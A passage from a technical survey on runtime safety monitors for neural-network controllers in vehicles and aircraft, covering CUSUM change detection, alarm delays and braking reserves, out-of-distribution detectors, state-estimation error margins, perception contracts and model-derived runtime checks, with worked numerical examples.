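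All of these tests were simulations. A quarter of a second also leaves a pilot little time to react. The guarantee assumes that the real aircraft's parameters are drawn at random from the distribution that the team used in the simulator. If the team chose that distribution badly, the 50 simulated failures may not resemble the real aircraft's failures, and the permitted miss rate does not apply to it.

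## Can the alarm come in time?

An alarm helps only if it sounds while the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. Unless a fault is large, a monitor needs several frames to tell it from normal variation, and the vehicle keeps moving during that time. This delay has a mathematical lower limit, and the detector's computing time adds more. The system must keep enough distance in reserve to cover the vehicle's travel during the total delay.

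### Finding a change at an unknown time

Suppose a monitor receives one novelty score per frame: x₁, x₂ and so on. While the system works normally, the scores are independent draws from a distribution P₀. A fault begins at an unknown frame ν, and from then on the scores come from a different distribution, P₁. The monitor raises its alarm at frame T. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection, and they judge a monitor by two averages:

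- The mean time to false alarm is the average of T when no fault ever occurs. Engineers require it to be at least some number of frames, γ.
- The worst-case average delay is the average number of frames from the fault to the alarm, for the least favourable starting frame and the least favourable scores before it.

In symbols, the worst-case average delay is the largest value, over every ν and every possible sequence of earlier scores, of

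E[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | x₁, …, x_{ν−1}],

where the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The statistician Gary Lorden proposed this criterion in 1971. Pollak later proposed a milder one that averages over the earlier scores instead of taking the worst, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains.

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. If p₀ and p₁ are the densities of the two distributions, the monitor starts with S₀ = 0 and computes

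S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(p₁(x_t) / p₀(x_t))).

The CUSUM test keeps a running sum, S_t, of each score's log-likelihood ratio and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold b. The log-likelihood ratio is positive when a score fits the faulty distribution better than the normal one. The test replaces negative sums with zero because a long normal period would otherwise push the sum far below zero and delay a later alarm.

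For example, suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault raises the mean to 1. The logarithm is then x − 1/2. Scores of −0.4, 0.3, 1.9, 0.8 and 1.6 give sums of 0, 0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.8.

If the scores are independent and engineers know both distributions, no other method has a smaller worst-case average delay. This holds for every choice of γ, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023). Lorden also worked out how small the delay can be. For large γ, it is approximately

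ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀).

D(P₁‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) when x comes from the faulty distribution. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains intuitively that each faulty frame adds D units of evidence on average, and that ln γ units are needed before the alarm to keep false alarms rare.

### How far the car travels before the alarm

The Gaussian example has a divergence of 0.5. If engineers allow one false alarm per million frames, the delay is

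ln(1,000,000) / 0.5 = 13.8 / 0.5 ≈ 28 frames.

At ten frames a second, the alarm sounds 2.8 seconds after the fault begins. A car moving at 20 m/s travels about 55 metres in this time, more than the 40 metres it needs to brake to a stop. If the fault begins when an obstacle is 55 metres away, the car reaches the obstacle at about the moment the alarm sounds.

The formula is approximate at any finite γ. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) notes that a CUSUM threshold of ln γ guarantees the required mean time to false alarm. In this example that threshold is 13.8, and the average delay is about 28 frames. Under a standard approximation for Gaussian scores, a threshold of 12.0 is enough, which cuts the delay to about 24 frames, during which the car still travels 48 metres.

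Accumulating evidence still greatly speeds up the detection of small faults. A monitor that judges each frame separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would need an average of more than 11,000 frames, or about 19 minutes, to detect this fault. The gain is smaller for large faults. If a fault raises the score by three standard deviations and engineers allow one false alarm per 10,000 frames, a monitor that judges frames separately needs about four frames to detect it, and CUSUM needs about two.

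The size of the fault affects the delay much more than the false-alarm requirement does. Lorden's formula gives these delays and distances at 20 m/s:

| Mean time to false alarm | Score rises by one standard deviation (D = 0.5) | Score rises by three (D = 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frames (100 seconds) | 14 frames, 28 m | 1.5 frames, 3 m |
| 1 million frames (28 hours) | 28 frames, 55 m | 3.1 frames, 6 m |
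| 1 billion frames (3 years) | 41 frames, 83 m | 4.6 frames, 9 m |

Accepting a false alarm every 100 seconds instead of every 28 hours only halves the delay. A score that separates faulty frames from normal ones more clearly can cut the delay by a factor of nine. A faster camera shortens the delay less than the formula predicts, because consecutive frames share much of their information.

### Keeping distance in reserve

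The remedy is to let the network control the system only in states from which the system can still recover after the delay. If R is the recoverable set and d is the longest delay the design allows, then R_d is the smaller set of states from which the system will stay in R for the next d seconds, whatever the network commands. The switch hands control to the fallback when the system is about to leave R_d. If a fault begins inside R_d and the alarm sounds within d seconds, the system is still in R when the fallback takes over.

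This works even if the fault affects the camera that measures the distance to the obstacle. Until the fault begins, the measurement is good, so the switch can use it to keep the car inside R_d. Afterwards the measurement may be wrong, but the alarm still has d seconds to arrive. The fallback must then work without the camera, as in Fallback-Safe MPC.

For the car from the braking example, suppose d is 2.8 seconds and a faulty network could accelerate at 2 m/s² throughout:

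- The speed rises to 20 + 2 × 2.8 = 25.6 m/s.
- The car covers 20 × 2.8 + ½ × 2 × 2.8² = 63.8 metres.
- Stopping from the new speed takes 25.6²/10 = 65.5 metres.

The fallback must therefore take over at about 129 metres from the obstacle, compared with 42.8 metres when the only delay was the 0.1 seconds between checks. A simple limiter that stopped the network from speeding up would reduce this to 96 metres. Halving the speed to 10 m/s would reduce it to 60 metres, even without the limiter.

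Lorden's delay is an average over the scores that follow the fault, so it is too short to use as d. In the Gaussian example, about one alarm in twenty takes nearly five seconds or longer. Allowing five seconds would raise the handover distance to 215 metres. Since the delay has no maximum, engineers have to choose a value of d that the delay rarely exceeds and accept the remaining risk. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes a model by Kaczmarek that uses a monitor's measured error rates and spread of delays to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period. The model assumes random errors, so it does not cover an attacker who deliberately delays the alarm.

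The delay also includes the wait for the next check. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) notes that the interval between checks has to suit every speed and acceleration in the operational design domain.

A system can use a slow monitor if it keeps a safe fallback available while the monitor runs. In AESOP, which Sinha and colleagues built in 2024, a fast onboard detector flags an anomaly, and a much slower model then chooses a fallback. The controller keeps the possible fallbacks within reach during the wait. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), AESOP reached a safe recovery region in every test scenario, far more often than a planner that ignored the waiting time.

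### Betting against normal operation

CUSUM needs both distributions, but engineers seldom know what scores a fault will produce. A martingale test needs only conformal p-values, which are evenly spread between 0 and 1 for normal inputs. It treats them as a series of bets that something is wrong. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each frame by

εp^{ε−1},

where p is the frame's p-value and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The average of this factor over evenly spread p-values is exactly 1, so on average the bets gain nothing while the system is normal. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the stake to 125.

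If the p-values are independent, the stake has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 during normal operation, however long the run. But the stake usually shrinks towards zero over a long normal period, and it then has to recover before it can trigger an alarm.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents two detectors that avoid this problem. One uses an autoencoder that produces several slightly different reconstructions of each frame. The detector turns the reconstruction errors into p-values and computes a stake for the frame from them. A CUSUM adds up the logarithms of the stakes, minus a constant. The other detector, SVDD, uses a network trained to map normal images close to a single point. It scores each frame by its distance from that point and computes the stake from only the most recent frames.

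Neither detector fully meets the conditions for a fair bet. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that consecutive frames are correlated, but assume that frames in a short window are close enough to exchangeable. Reconstructions of a single image are also likely to have similar errors. In one normal run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly and the p-values fell. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore chose the alarm thresholds by searching for settings with a short delay, so no theorem guarantees the false-alarm figures they measured.

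The detectors were tested on a simulated emergency braking system. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a neural network estimated the distance from camera images. In 92 of 200 runs, simulated rain gradually became heavier than any in the training images. In one of these runs, the distance error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

Both detectors caught all 92 cases and raised at most two false alarms in the 108 normal runs. The average delay was between 12 and 21 frames, depending on the settings. At 20 frames a second, that is 0.6 to 1.04 seconds, during which a car at 95 km/h travels 16 to 28 metres. Cai and Koutsoukos ended each simulation at the alarm, so they did not test whether a fallback could then have stopped the car.

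The test is also too short to support a strict limit on false alarms. A typical run lasted about 140 frames, so the normal runs contain roughly 15,000 frames in total. By the 3/n rule, no false alarms in 15,000 frames supports a claim of at most one false alarm per 5,000 frames. Reaching one per million would probably require higher thresholds and longer delays.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies a similar betting test to a network meant to certify a system's safety, like the neural certificates of Henzinger and colleagues. The monitor tracks the system's path and accumulates evidence against the certificate's condition on its average change. If the condition is true, the probability of a false alarm during a run stays below a chosen level, no matter when the run ends.

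### A detector that was too slow for its robot

Lorden's limit is measured in frames and doesn't include the time a computer needs to process them. In the braking experiment, a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. The SVDD detector took about 2 milliseconds per frame, while the autoencoder took 37 milliseconds with ten reconstructions and 75 with twenty. With twenty, the autoencoder would fall further behind with every frame or have to skip some.

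Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, measured the effect on a real machine. Their Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot controlled by a cheap single-board computer (a Raspberry Pi), followed a lane towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away. An autoencoder-based detector scored the camera images and stopped the robot as soon as one score exceeded a threshold.

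The robot hit the obstacle in 5 of 40 runs. In every run, before the robot reached the obstacle, the camera captured at least one image that scored above the detector's threshold. In the five collisions, the detector returned its result only after the impact.

Most of the delay was the detector's own computing time. Passing images and motor commands between programs took very little. The detector took a median of 0.54 seconds per image, but its last two runs before each collision were both slower than that, and the slowest took 1.33 seconds. Yuhas and colleagues suggest that the operating system was one cause of the slow runs, because it did not guarantee that the detector would get processor time when it needed it.

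A delay budget has to allow for two of these computing times, because an obstacle may appear just after the detector has started on an image. The detector must then finish that image before it can process a new one. The two runs take 1.1 seconds at the median speed, but they took 2.5 seconds before the worst collision, so a budget based on the median would have allowed less than half the time needed.

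Yuhas and colleagues suggest driving more slowly or lowering the threshold. The threshold was already low enough to flag about 20% of normal images, so lowering it further would cause more unnecessary stops. An operating system with guaranteed response times would address the long delays directly.

### Watching a network's prediction errors

Self-driving cars use networks to predict where nearby vehicles will go. A car can later observe where they went, so a monitor can track the network's errors without relying on how unusual its inputs look. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply quickest change detection to these errors on several real driving datasets.

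Prediction errors also change during normal driving. They tend to be small on a quiet motorway and large at a busy junction, so a monitor with one fixed threshold can be too sensitive at the junction and too slow on the motorway. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) therefore model the errors as coming from a low-error mode and a high-error mode. Their Mode-Aware CUSUM estimates the current mode from the latest error and keeps a separate sum and threshold for each mode.

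When the modes switched in a pattern typical of traffic, the average delay fell from 18.7 steps with an ordinary CUSUM to 11.2, and the mean time to false alarm rose from about 1,200 steps to 2,200. At ten steps a second, that would still mean a false alarm about every four minutes. If the delay grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, as in Lorden's formula, extending that time to a million steps would raise the delay to about 20 steps.

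Guo and Su also measured how much longer detection takes when the faulty distribution isn't fully known. The delay was 8.2 steps when the monitor had the full distribution, 9.1 when it had only the mean and variance, and 12.4 when it had only an assumed minimum rise in errors. The false-alarm rate in this test was about 0.035, or one false alarm every 29 steps by the paper's definition. A practical system would need stricter thresholds, which would lengthen all three delays.

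*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, March 2026) presents a method that needs no information about the faulty distribution. The method assumes that normal errors follow a hidden Markov model, in which the probabilities of the next mode depend only on the current one. The monitor groups the errors into blocks of 50 and compares each block's pairs of consecutive errors with pairs from normal driving. It then subtracts a fixed allowance for noise from the differences and adds them up.

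Guo and Su prove that the mean time to false alarm grows exponentially with the alarm threshold, while the delay grows only linearly. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, as in Lorden's limit. The proof assumes the fault changes the errors by more than the allowance for noise, so it doesn't cover smaller changes.

In tests on three driving datasets, the method reduced the detection delay by 15% to 35%. In one comparison, it took 17.5 steps and Mode-Aware CUSUM took 26.9. The 17.5 figure is hard to interpret because the algorithm, as published, can raise an alarm only at the end of a block. A fault that begins early in a block should take almost 50 steps to detect, yet the paper reports this figure as the worst-case average. A note in the paper mentions a sliding window, which might explain the difference. The comparison also gives the mean time to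 false alarm as "2" without a unit. If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in the 2025 paper, it means a false alarm every 100 steps on average.

The researchers in both studies created artificial faults by altering the recorded paths of nearby vehicles. In the 2026 study, the changes averaged half a metre and more than doubled the prediction error. Each artificial fault has an exact starting time, but real faults may begin more gradually. If the monitor averages the error over a three-second prediction, it also has to wait three seconds to see how the prediction turned out, and the reported delays do not include this wait.

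### Why ranking scores hide delay

Many studies of novelty detectors report only AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks faulty inputs above normal ones. In July 2026, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measured both ranking and delay for eight detectors. They used a network that lands a simulated spacecraft and introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control. Each fault began at step 166 of a run of up to 500 steps. If a detector never raised an alarm, they recorded a delay of 334 steps, the time remaining. The results for five of the detectors were:

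| What the detector measures | AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Estimated density | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Accumulated deviation (CUSUM) | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The detector with the best ranking score was the slowest of the eight. For one kind of fault, it raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

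A detector can have an almost perfect AUROC and still never raise an alarm, because AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold. Suppose a detector's scores are normally between 1 and 2 but once reached 10 during calibration, and engineers set the threshold at 10. If a fault raises the scores to between 3 and 4, nearly every faulty score is higher than nearly every normal one, so the AUROC is almost perfect, but the alarm never sounds because the scores stay below 10. Mittag and colleagues give a similar explanation for their slowest detector, whose threshold was the highest score it had given to held-out normal data.

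AUROC also gives late frames the same weight as early ones. A detector that did no better than chance on the first 30 frames after a fault but ranked the next 304 perfectly would have an AUROC of about 0.95. At ten frames a second, its alarm would come at least three seconds late.

The optimal version of CUSUM requires the faulty distribution, which the benchmark did not provide. The version tested instead added up deviations from a normal average, so its poor result does not contradict CUSUM's optimality.

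A short delay can be misleading too, since a detector that raises constant alarms has no delay. Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at a high percentile of normal scores but used the stricter maximum for the slowest detector, so part of its delay comes from that choice. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same mean time to false alarm before measuring the delay. The results also come from a single simulated spacecraft and one trained network, so the detectors could rank differently on another system.

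## How is membership decided when the state is only estimated?

If the proof covers the numbers that the network receives, the monitor can test those numbers exactly, even if they are poor estimates of the true state. The speed limit in the two-input example holds for every pair of readings in the box, even if a broken sensor produced them.

Many proofs cover the true physical state, such as the true distances and speeds in a recoverable set, but a monitor has only estimates of these values. In the standard design that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the safety mechanism takes the state as an input, so any error in the estimate affects the decision whether to intervene.

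### Shrinking the region by the error

If an estimate x̂ is always within Δ of the true value x, then x could be anywhere from x̂ − Δ to x̂ + Δ. The safe rule is to accept the input only if this whole range is inside the verified region, because any value in the range might be the true one.

If the region runs from l to u, the rule requires

x̂ − Δ ≥ l and x̂ + Δ ≤ u, which is the same as l + Δ ≤ x̂ ≤ u − Δ.

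The monitor can therefore test the estimate against an eroded region, whose boundaries lie Δ further in. Engineers can calculate this region before deployment, so the runtime test takes no more work than a test against the original region. For a polytope, they tighten each inequality by the most the errors could add to its left-hand side. If each input can be off by up to 0.1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 becomes x̂₁ + x̂₂ ≤ 1.8.

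Erosion can remove most of a small region. If an isolated verified cell is 10 metres wide and the sensor can be off by up to 3 metres either way, the monitor can accept only estimates between 3 and 7 metres from one edge, which is 40% of the width. With three such inputs, 0.4³ = 6.4% of the volume remains. If the sensor can be off by more than 5 metres, the monitor can't accept any estimate.

Verified cells that touch each other lose much less. If the true value may be in either of two neighbouring cells, and the property holds in both, the monitor doesn't need to know which cell it is in. Only the outer boundary of the whole block moves inward:

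| Verified cells along each axis | Share of width accepted | Share of volume accepted (three inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 70% | 34% |
| 10 | 94% | 83% |

A gap in the block, however, makes the monitor reject more than the unverified cell. If the verifier fails on one cell in the middle of a row of ten, the monitor must also reject estimates up to 3 metres to either side of that cell. It then accepts 78 of the 90 verified metres. Near the boundary between two verified cells, the system can rely only on a conclusion that holds in both. If the proof guarantees a speed of at most 0.5 in one cell and 0.6 in the next, the system can rely only on the 0.6 limit there.

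The same reasoning applies to the recoverable set. In the braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s had to hand over to its fallback 42.8 metres from the obstacle. If its distance estimate may be 3 metres too high and its speed estimate 0.5 m/s too low, it has to hand over at an estimated distance of 47.9 metres.

Even when the vehicle's approximate state is known, its next command may be unsafe, because the controller also acts on the estimate. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) include this effect in their proof in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They model the estimate as the true state plus a bounded error, and calculate every state from which some sequence of errors and disturbances could lead to failure. The controller is safe from all other states. Engineers can always widen the bound to contain every error the system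 will meet, but Lin and colleagues note that this makes the analysis more conservative.

### What a 99% belief permits

Many estimators give a probability distribution instead of a hard limit on the error. A Kalman filter, for instance, combines measurements with a model of motion and reports a mean and a standard deviation. A Gaussian error has no maximum, so the rule for bounded errors would reject every estimate. Engineers can instead accept an estimate when the filter gives at least a 99% probability that the true state is in the region.

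If the filter reports a standard deviation of 1 metre for a position in the 10-metre cell, the estimate must be at least 2.33 metres from both edges to meet the 99% threshold, so only estimates in the middle 53% of the cell pass. If three inputs have independent errors and each meets the 99% threshold, the probability that all three are within bounds is only guaranteed to be at least 97%.

If the system uses the network when it is 99% sure that the state is inside the verified region, the true state can still be outside 1% of the time. At ten decisions a second, that could average one decision outside the region every ten seconds, though these would usually come in clusters. The certificate is still a proof, but it only probably applies at any given moment.

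Even this weaker guarantee requires the filter's probabilities to be accurate. Suppose a filter averages 25 distance readings, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, and the filter can report a 99% probability that the true position is inside the cell when the estimate is 0.93 metres inside the boundary. But if fog shifts all 25 readings by the same amount, averaging removes none of the error, and the real standard deviation is still 2 metres. The true position is then outside the cell about 32% of the time when the filter reports a 1% risk. Averaging more readings would lower the reported risk further without reducing the error.

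Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use recorded examples to calibrate the uncertainty in the state estimate. For each camera image, their system produces a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It then permits only actions that are safe from every state in the set. If one possible state requires a left turn and another requires a right turn, no action is permitted and the system is stuck.

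They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft and followed a taxiway's centreline. A network sorted each image into one of 15 states, each combining one of five positions with one of three headings. With 95% coverage, the robot was more likely to complete a run than a version that used only the network's single best answer. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, it left the taxiway less often, but the sets of possible states grew so large that it was very likely to get stuck and completed fewer runs.

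The 95% applies to one image, and the risk accumulates over a run. For a robot with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove that if each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, and the robot never gets stuck, the risk over n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1, the lowest value they tested, this limit is already 96% after 30 steps. They have not proved a similar limit for imperfect perception. One difficulty is that restricting the robot's actions changes the images it receives, so the calibration may no longer apply.

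### Checking measurements against a model of motion

A single measurement ignores what the system already knew. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, use earlier measurements too. A hybrid system combines discrete control decisions with continuous physical motion, and it is partially observable when sensors cannot measure some of its variables exactly. Their method assumes that every measurement is within a known distance Δ of the true value, and divides the work into two parts:

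1. Before deployment, engineers prove that if all the states within Δ of one measurement are safe, the controller's choices keep all the states within Δ of the next one safe too. This is the eroded-region rule, which Mitsch and Platzer call contraction.
2. At runtime, the monitor checks whether the model can explain the latest pair of measurements. It looks for a possible true value near the first measurement from which the model could reach a possible true value near the second.

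The first part must hold for every possible true value, while the second must hold for at least one. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the two parts together keep the true state safe, even though the monitor never has its exact value. If the measurements are inconsistent with the model, a fallback takes over.

Checking only neighbouring pairs of measurements can miss a slow drift. In one of their examples, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed with an error of up to 0.1, and the model assumes that speed is constant. Suppose the measurements are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. Neighbouring measurements differ by less than 0.2, so each neighbouring pair is consistent with a constant speed. All three together are not, because the first implies a true speed of at most 0.60 and the third implies at least 0.70.

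Their improved monitor therefore keeps a running interval of possible true values. After the first measurement the interval is 0.40 to 0.60, and after the second it is 0.55 to 0.60. The third measurement leaves no possible value, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs to store only the current interval, not the earlier measurements.

The interval also avoids some of the rejections that erosion causes. Suppose a stationary vehicle is in the 10-metre cell, its sensor has an error of up to 3 metres, and two measurements give 2.5 and 8 metres. Neither measurement alone proves that the vehicle is in the cell, because the first allows positions down to −0.5 metres and the second up to 11. Together they place the vehicle between 5 and 5.5 metres, well inside the cell. For a moving vehicle, the monitor first shifts the interval by the distance travelled, and widens it if that distance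 is uncertain.

In simulations with random sensor errors, the monitor for a train controller accepted 98% of the steps that followed the model and none that did not. For a water tank, 6% of the steps the monitor accepted did not follow the model.

All of this depends on the sensor's error staying within its stated bound. A sensor that always reads 5 metres too high would pass the consistency check for a stationary vehicle, because its measurements agree with each other. The running interval would then narrow around the wrong position.

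### When vision checks itself

A laser rangefinder may come with a specified maximum error, but a neural network that estimates distance from camera images does not. If the network misses an obstacle and its output shows a clear road, the estimated state is far inside the recoverable set, so the monitor accepts it and misses the error it was supposed to catch. A wider margin helps only if there is a known bound on the network's error.

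Some runtime methods either assume this problem has already been handled or avoid it. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) assumes that the system has already constructed its set of apparently safe states cautiously enough to allow for sensing errors, and its guarantees depend on that assumption. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* checks conditions on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image, instead of estimating a physical state. It acknowledges that two embeddings can be close even when the difference between them matters to the monitored condition.

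Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analyse the system without its vision network. Their example is an aircraft that taxis using TaxiNet, a network that estimates its distance from the centreline and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. The analysis goes as follows:

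1. Model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states, with three zones for position and three for heading in the simplest version.
2. Confirm that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct.
3. Let the estimates take any value, and work backwards from the unsafe states to find the sequences of estimates that can lead to them.
4. Keep all the other sequences. They form the weakest assumption, meaning the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety.

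Checking this assumption directly requires both the estimates and the true positions, but the system uses a network because the true positions aren't available. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also generate an assumption about the estimates alone. This works because the aircraft starts from a known position, the estimates determine the controller's commands, and the commands determine how the modelled aircraft moves. The monitor can therefore compute the aircraft's position without assuming that any estimate is correct.

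If the aircraft starts on the centreline and the network wrongly places it to the left, the controller turns right, which takes the aircraft into the right-hand zone, still heading right. The monitor now accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left. Any other estimate would take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far, so the monitor aborts before the controller can act on it. The monitor accepts wrong estimates that lead to the same command as correct ones, because they are harmless.

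The simplest monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 303 possible estimates, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709.

This removes the circularity, but the guarantee then depends on the starting position and the model of the aircraft's motion. In the simplest model, a command always has the same effect, so if a gust of wind pushed a real aircraft sideways, the monitor's calculated position would be wrong and the monitor could not detect the error.

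The monitor also interrupts long runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and calculated how often the assumption would fail. The probability of an abort approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Without a way to confirm its position and start again, the aircraft would stop on almost every long run.

### Bounding the vision error

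A perception contract is a bound on the vision system's error that depends on the true state. For each true state x, it specifies a set M(x) of permitted estimates. An early version, in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), used simple formulas to calculate the centre and size of this set for a lane-keeping car. As Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Refining Perception Contracts*, a contract has to meet two conditions:

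- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the vision system's estimate is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the whole system stays safe whatever estimates in M(x) the controller receives.

A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. The method can also look circular, because engineers need to know which states the system can reach before they can build the contract used to prove which states it can reach. Li and colleagues reply that a very rough overestimate is enough to begin with, and that the resulting contract can then be used to prove much tighter limits.

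They applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. An algorithm removed lighting conditions until it could prove correctness for those that remained. The results showed that a low sun could dazzle the vision system in normal daylight but helped it in dimmer light. All 30 test landings under the remaining conditions met the safety requirement, compared with 2 of 10 under the removed conditions.

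The correctness proof is rigorous, but it assumes that every state estimate is within the contract, which was checked only by sampling. In the accepted lighting conditions, 92.4% of the sampled estimates were within the contract. For a drone flying through gates, the figure was 72.4%. The rates were higher along simulated flights, at 98.6% and 93.6% respectively. All of these rates apply only to the distribution that the team sampled from.

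At runtime, the monitor needs the contract in reverse, because it knows the estimate and not the true state. Given an estimate y, the possible true states are

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}.

If the vision system conforms to its contract, the true state is in this set, so the monitor can apply the same rule as before and accept only if the whole set lies in the verified region. Suppose the contract requires distance estimates to be within 10% of the true distance. An estimate of 50 metres then means a true distance between 50/1.1 = 45.5 and 50/0.9 = 55.6 metres. The car that must hand over at a true distance of 42.8 metres would have to hand over at an estimated 47.1 metres.

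Researchers usually learn this reverse mapping from data. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used one to land a quadcopter safely on a pad where a controller without it failed. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested another on simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the car in front. Their controller acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one.

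The cars finished all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception, but only 9 with the vision system, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the journey time. In the remaining 12, the true state was outside the predicted set at some point, so the safety theorem did not apply. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues learned the mapping with a second neural network, so the check still depended on a learned component. They expect any method that learns from data to have the same weakness.

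### What independent sensors add

A sensor with a known error bound can avoid the circularity if it does not depend on the vision network. It can be much less precise than the network, because staying on the pavement is easier than following the centreline. If the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and a satellite position is accurate to 3 metres, the monitor can accept measured positions up to 5 metres from the centreline. The aircraft still uses the camera for precise steering, but the safety argument doesn't rely on it. Păsăreanu and colleagues also suggest that other sensors could supply the true positions their less restrictive assumption needs.

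Two sensors also provide a consistency check. If the ranges of positions they allow do not overlap, at least one sensor has exceeded its error bound. If the ranges overlap and both bounds hold, the true position is in the overlap, so the monitor can use a smaller margin.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose each is wrong once in 1,000 measurements. If their failures are independent, both are wrong once in a million. If half of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause such as fog, both are wrong about once in 2,000. A second camera, or a second network that uses the same camera, may therefore add little.

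The three conventional monitors in Cofer's taxiing demonstration are not fully independent. The image-based monitor uses the same camera view as the network, and its estimate resets the satellite monitor's position. The inertial monitor starts from the best estimate from the other two. A mistake in finding the centreline could therefore spread to all three.

The resets are hard to avoid because a monitor that calculates position by adding up measured velocity also adds up the errors. With a constant sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s, the position is off by 3 metres after 30 seconds and by 8 metres after 80 seconds, which uses up the whole 8-metre margin. The monitor then needs a position fix from another sensor, and any error in that fix carries over into the monitor's position estimate.

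## Can the assumptions behind a proof be monitored together?

Even a perfect estimate of the current state would settle only one of the assumptions behind a proof about a whole control loop. The braking example relies on at least three: the car starts further from the obstacle than its stopping distance, its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², and its sensors stay within their error bounds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) sorts such assumptions in the same way, into initial states, equations of motion, and the relation between measurements and the true state.

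A monitor can check several of these assumptions together. It can test whether the observed motion fits the model in the proof, or it can estimate the probability that all the assumptions hold.

### Deriving the check from the proof

Engineers who write runtime checks by hand can easily leave out an assumption the proof relied on. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives the checks from the verified model. It turns a model of a controller and its physical surroundings into an arithmetic condition on pairs of measurements.

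The running example is a water tank that must not overflow. At least once every ε seconds, the controller measures the level x and chooses a flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The model allows any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level, so the tank cannot overfill before the next decision. It also assumes that the level changes at exactly the rate f. From these assumptions, a theorem prover shows that the level always stays between 0 and m.

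Write f⁺ for the chosen flow, t⁺ for the time since the decision and x⁺ for the new level. The runtime condition is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε,  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺,  x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9, and the controller sets the flow every two seconds. It may choose a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.4, the model predicts that the tank will contain 9.8 litres two seconds later. A measurement of 9.9 litres violates the condition even though the tank has not overflowed, because water is entering 0.05 litres per second faster than predicted.

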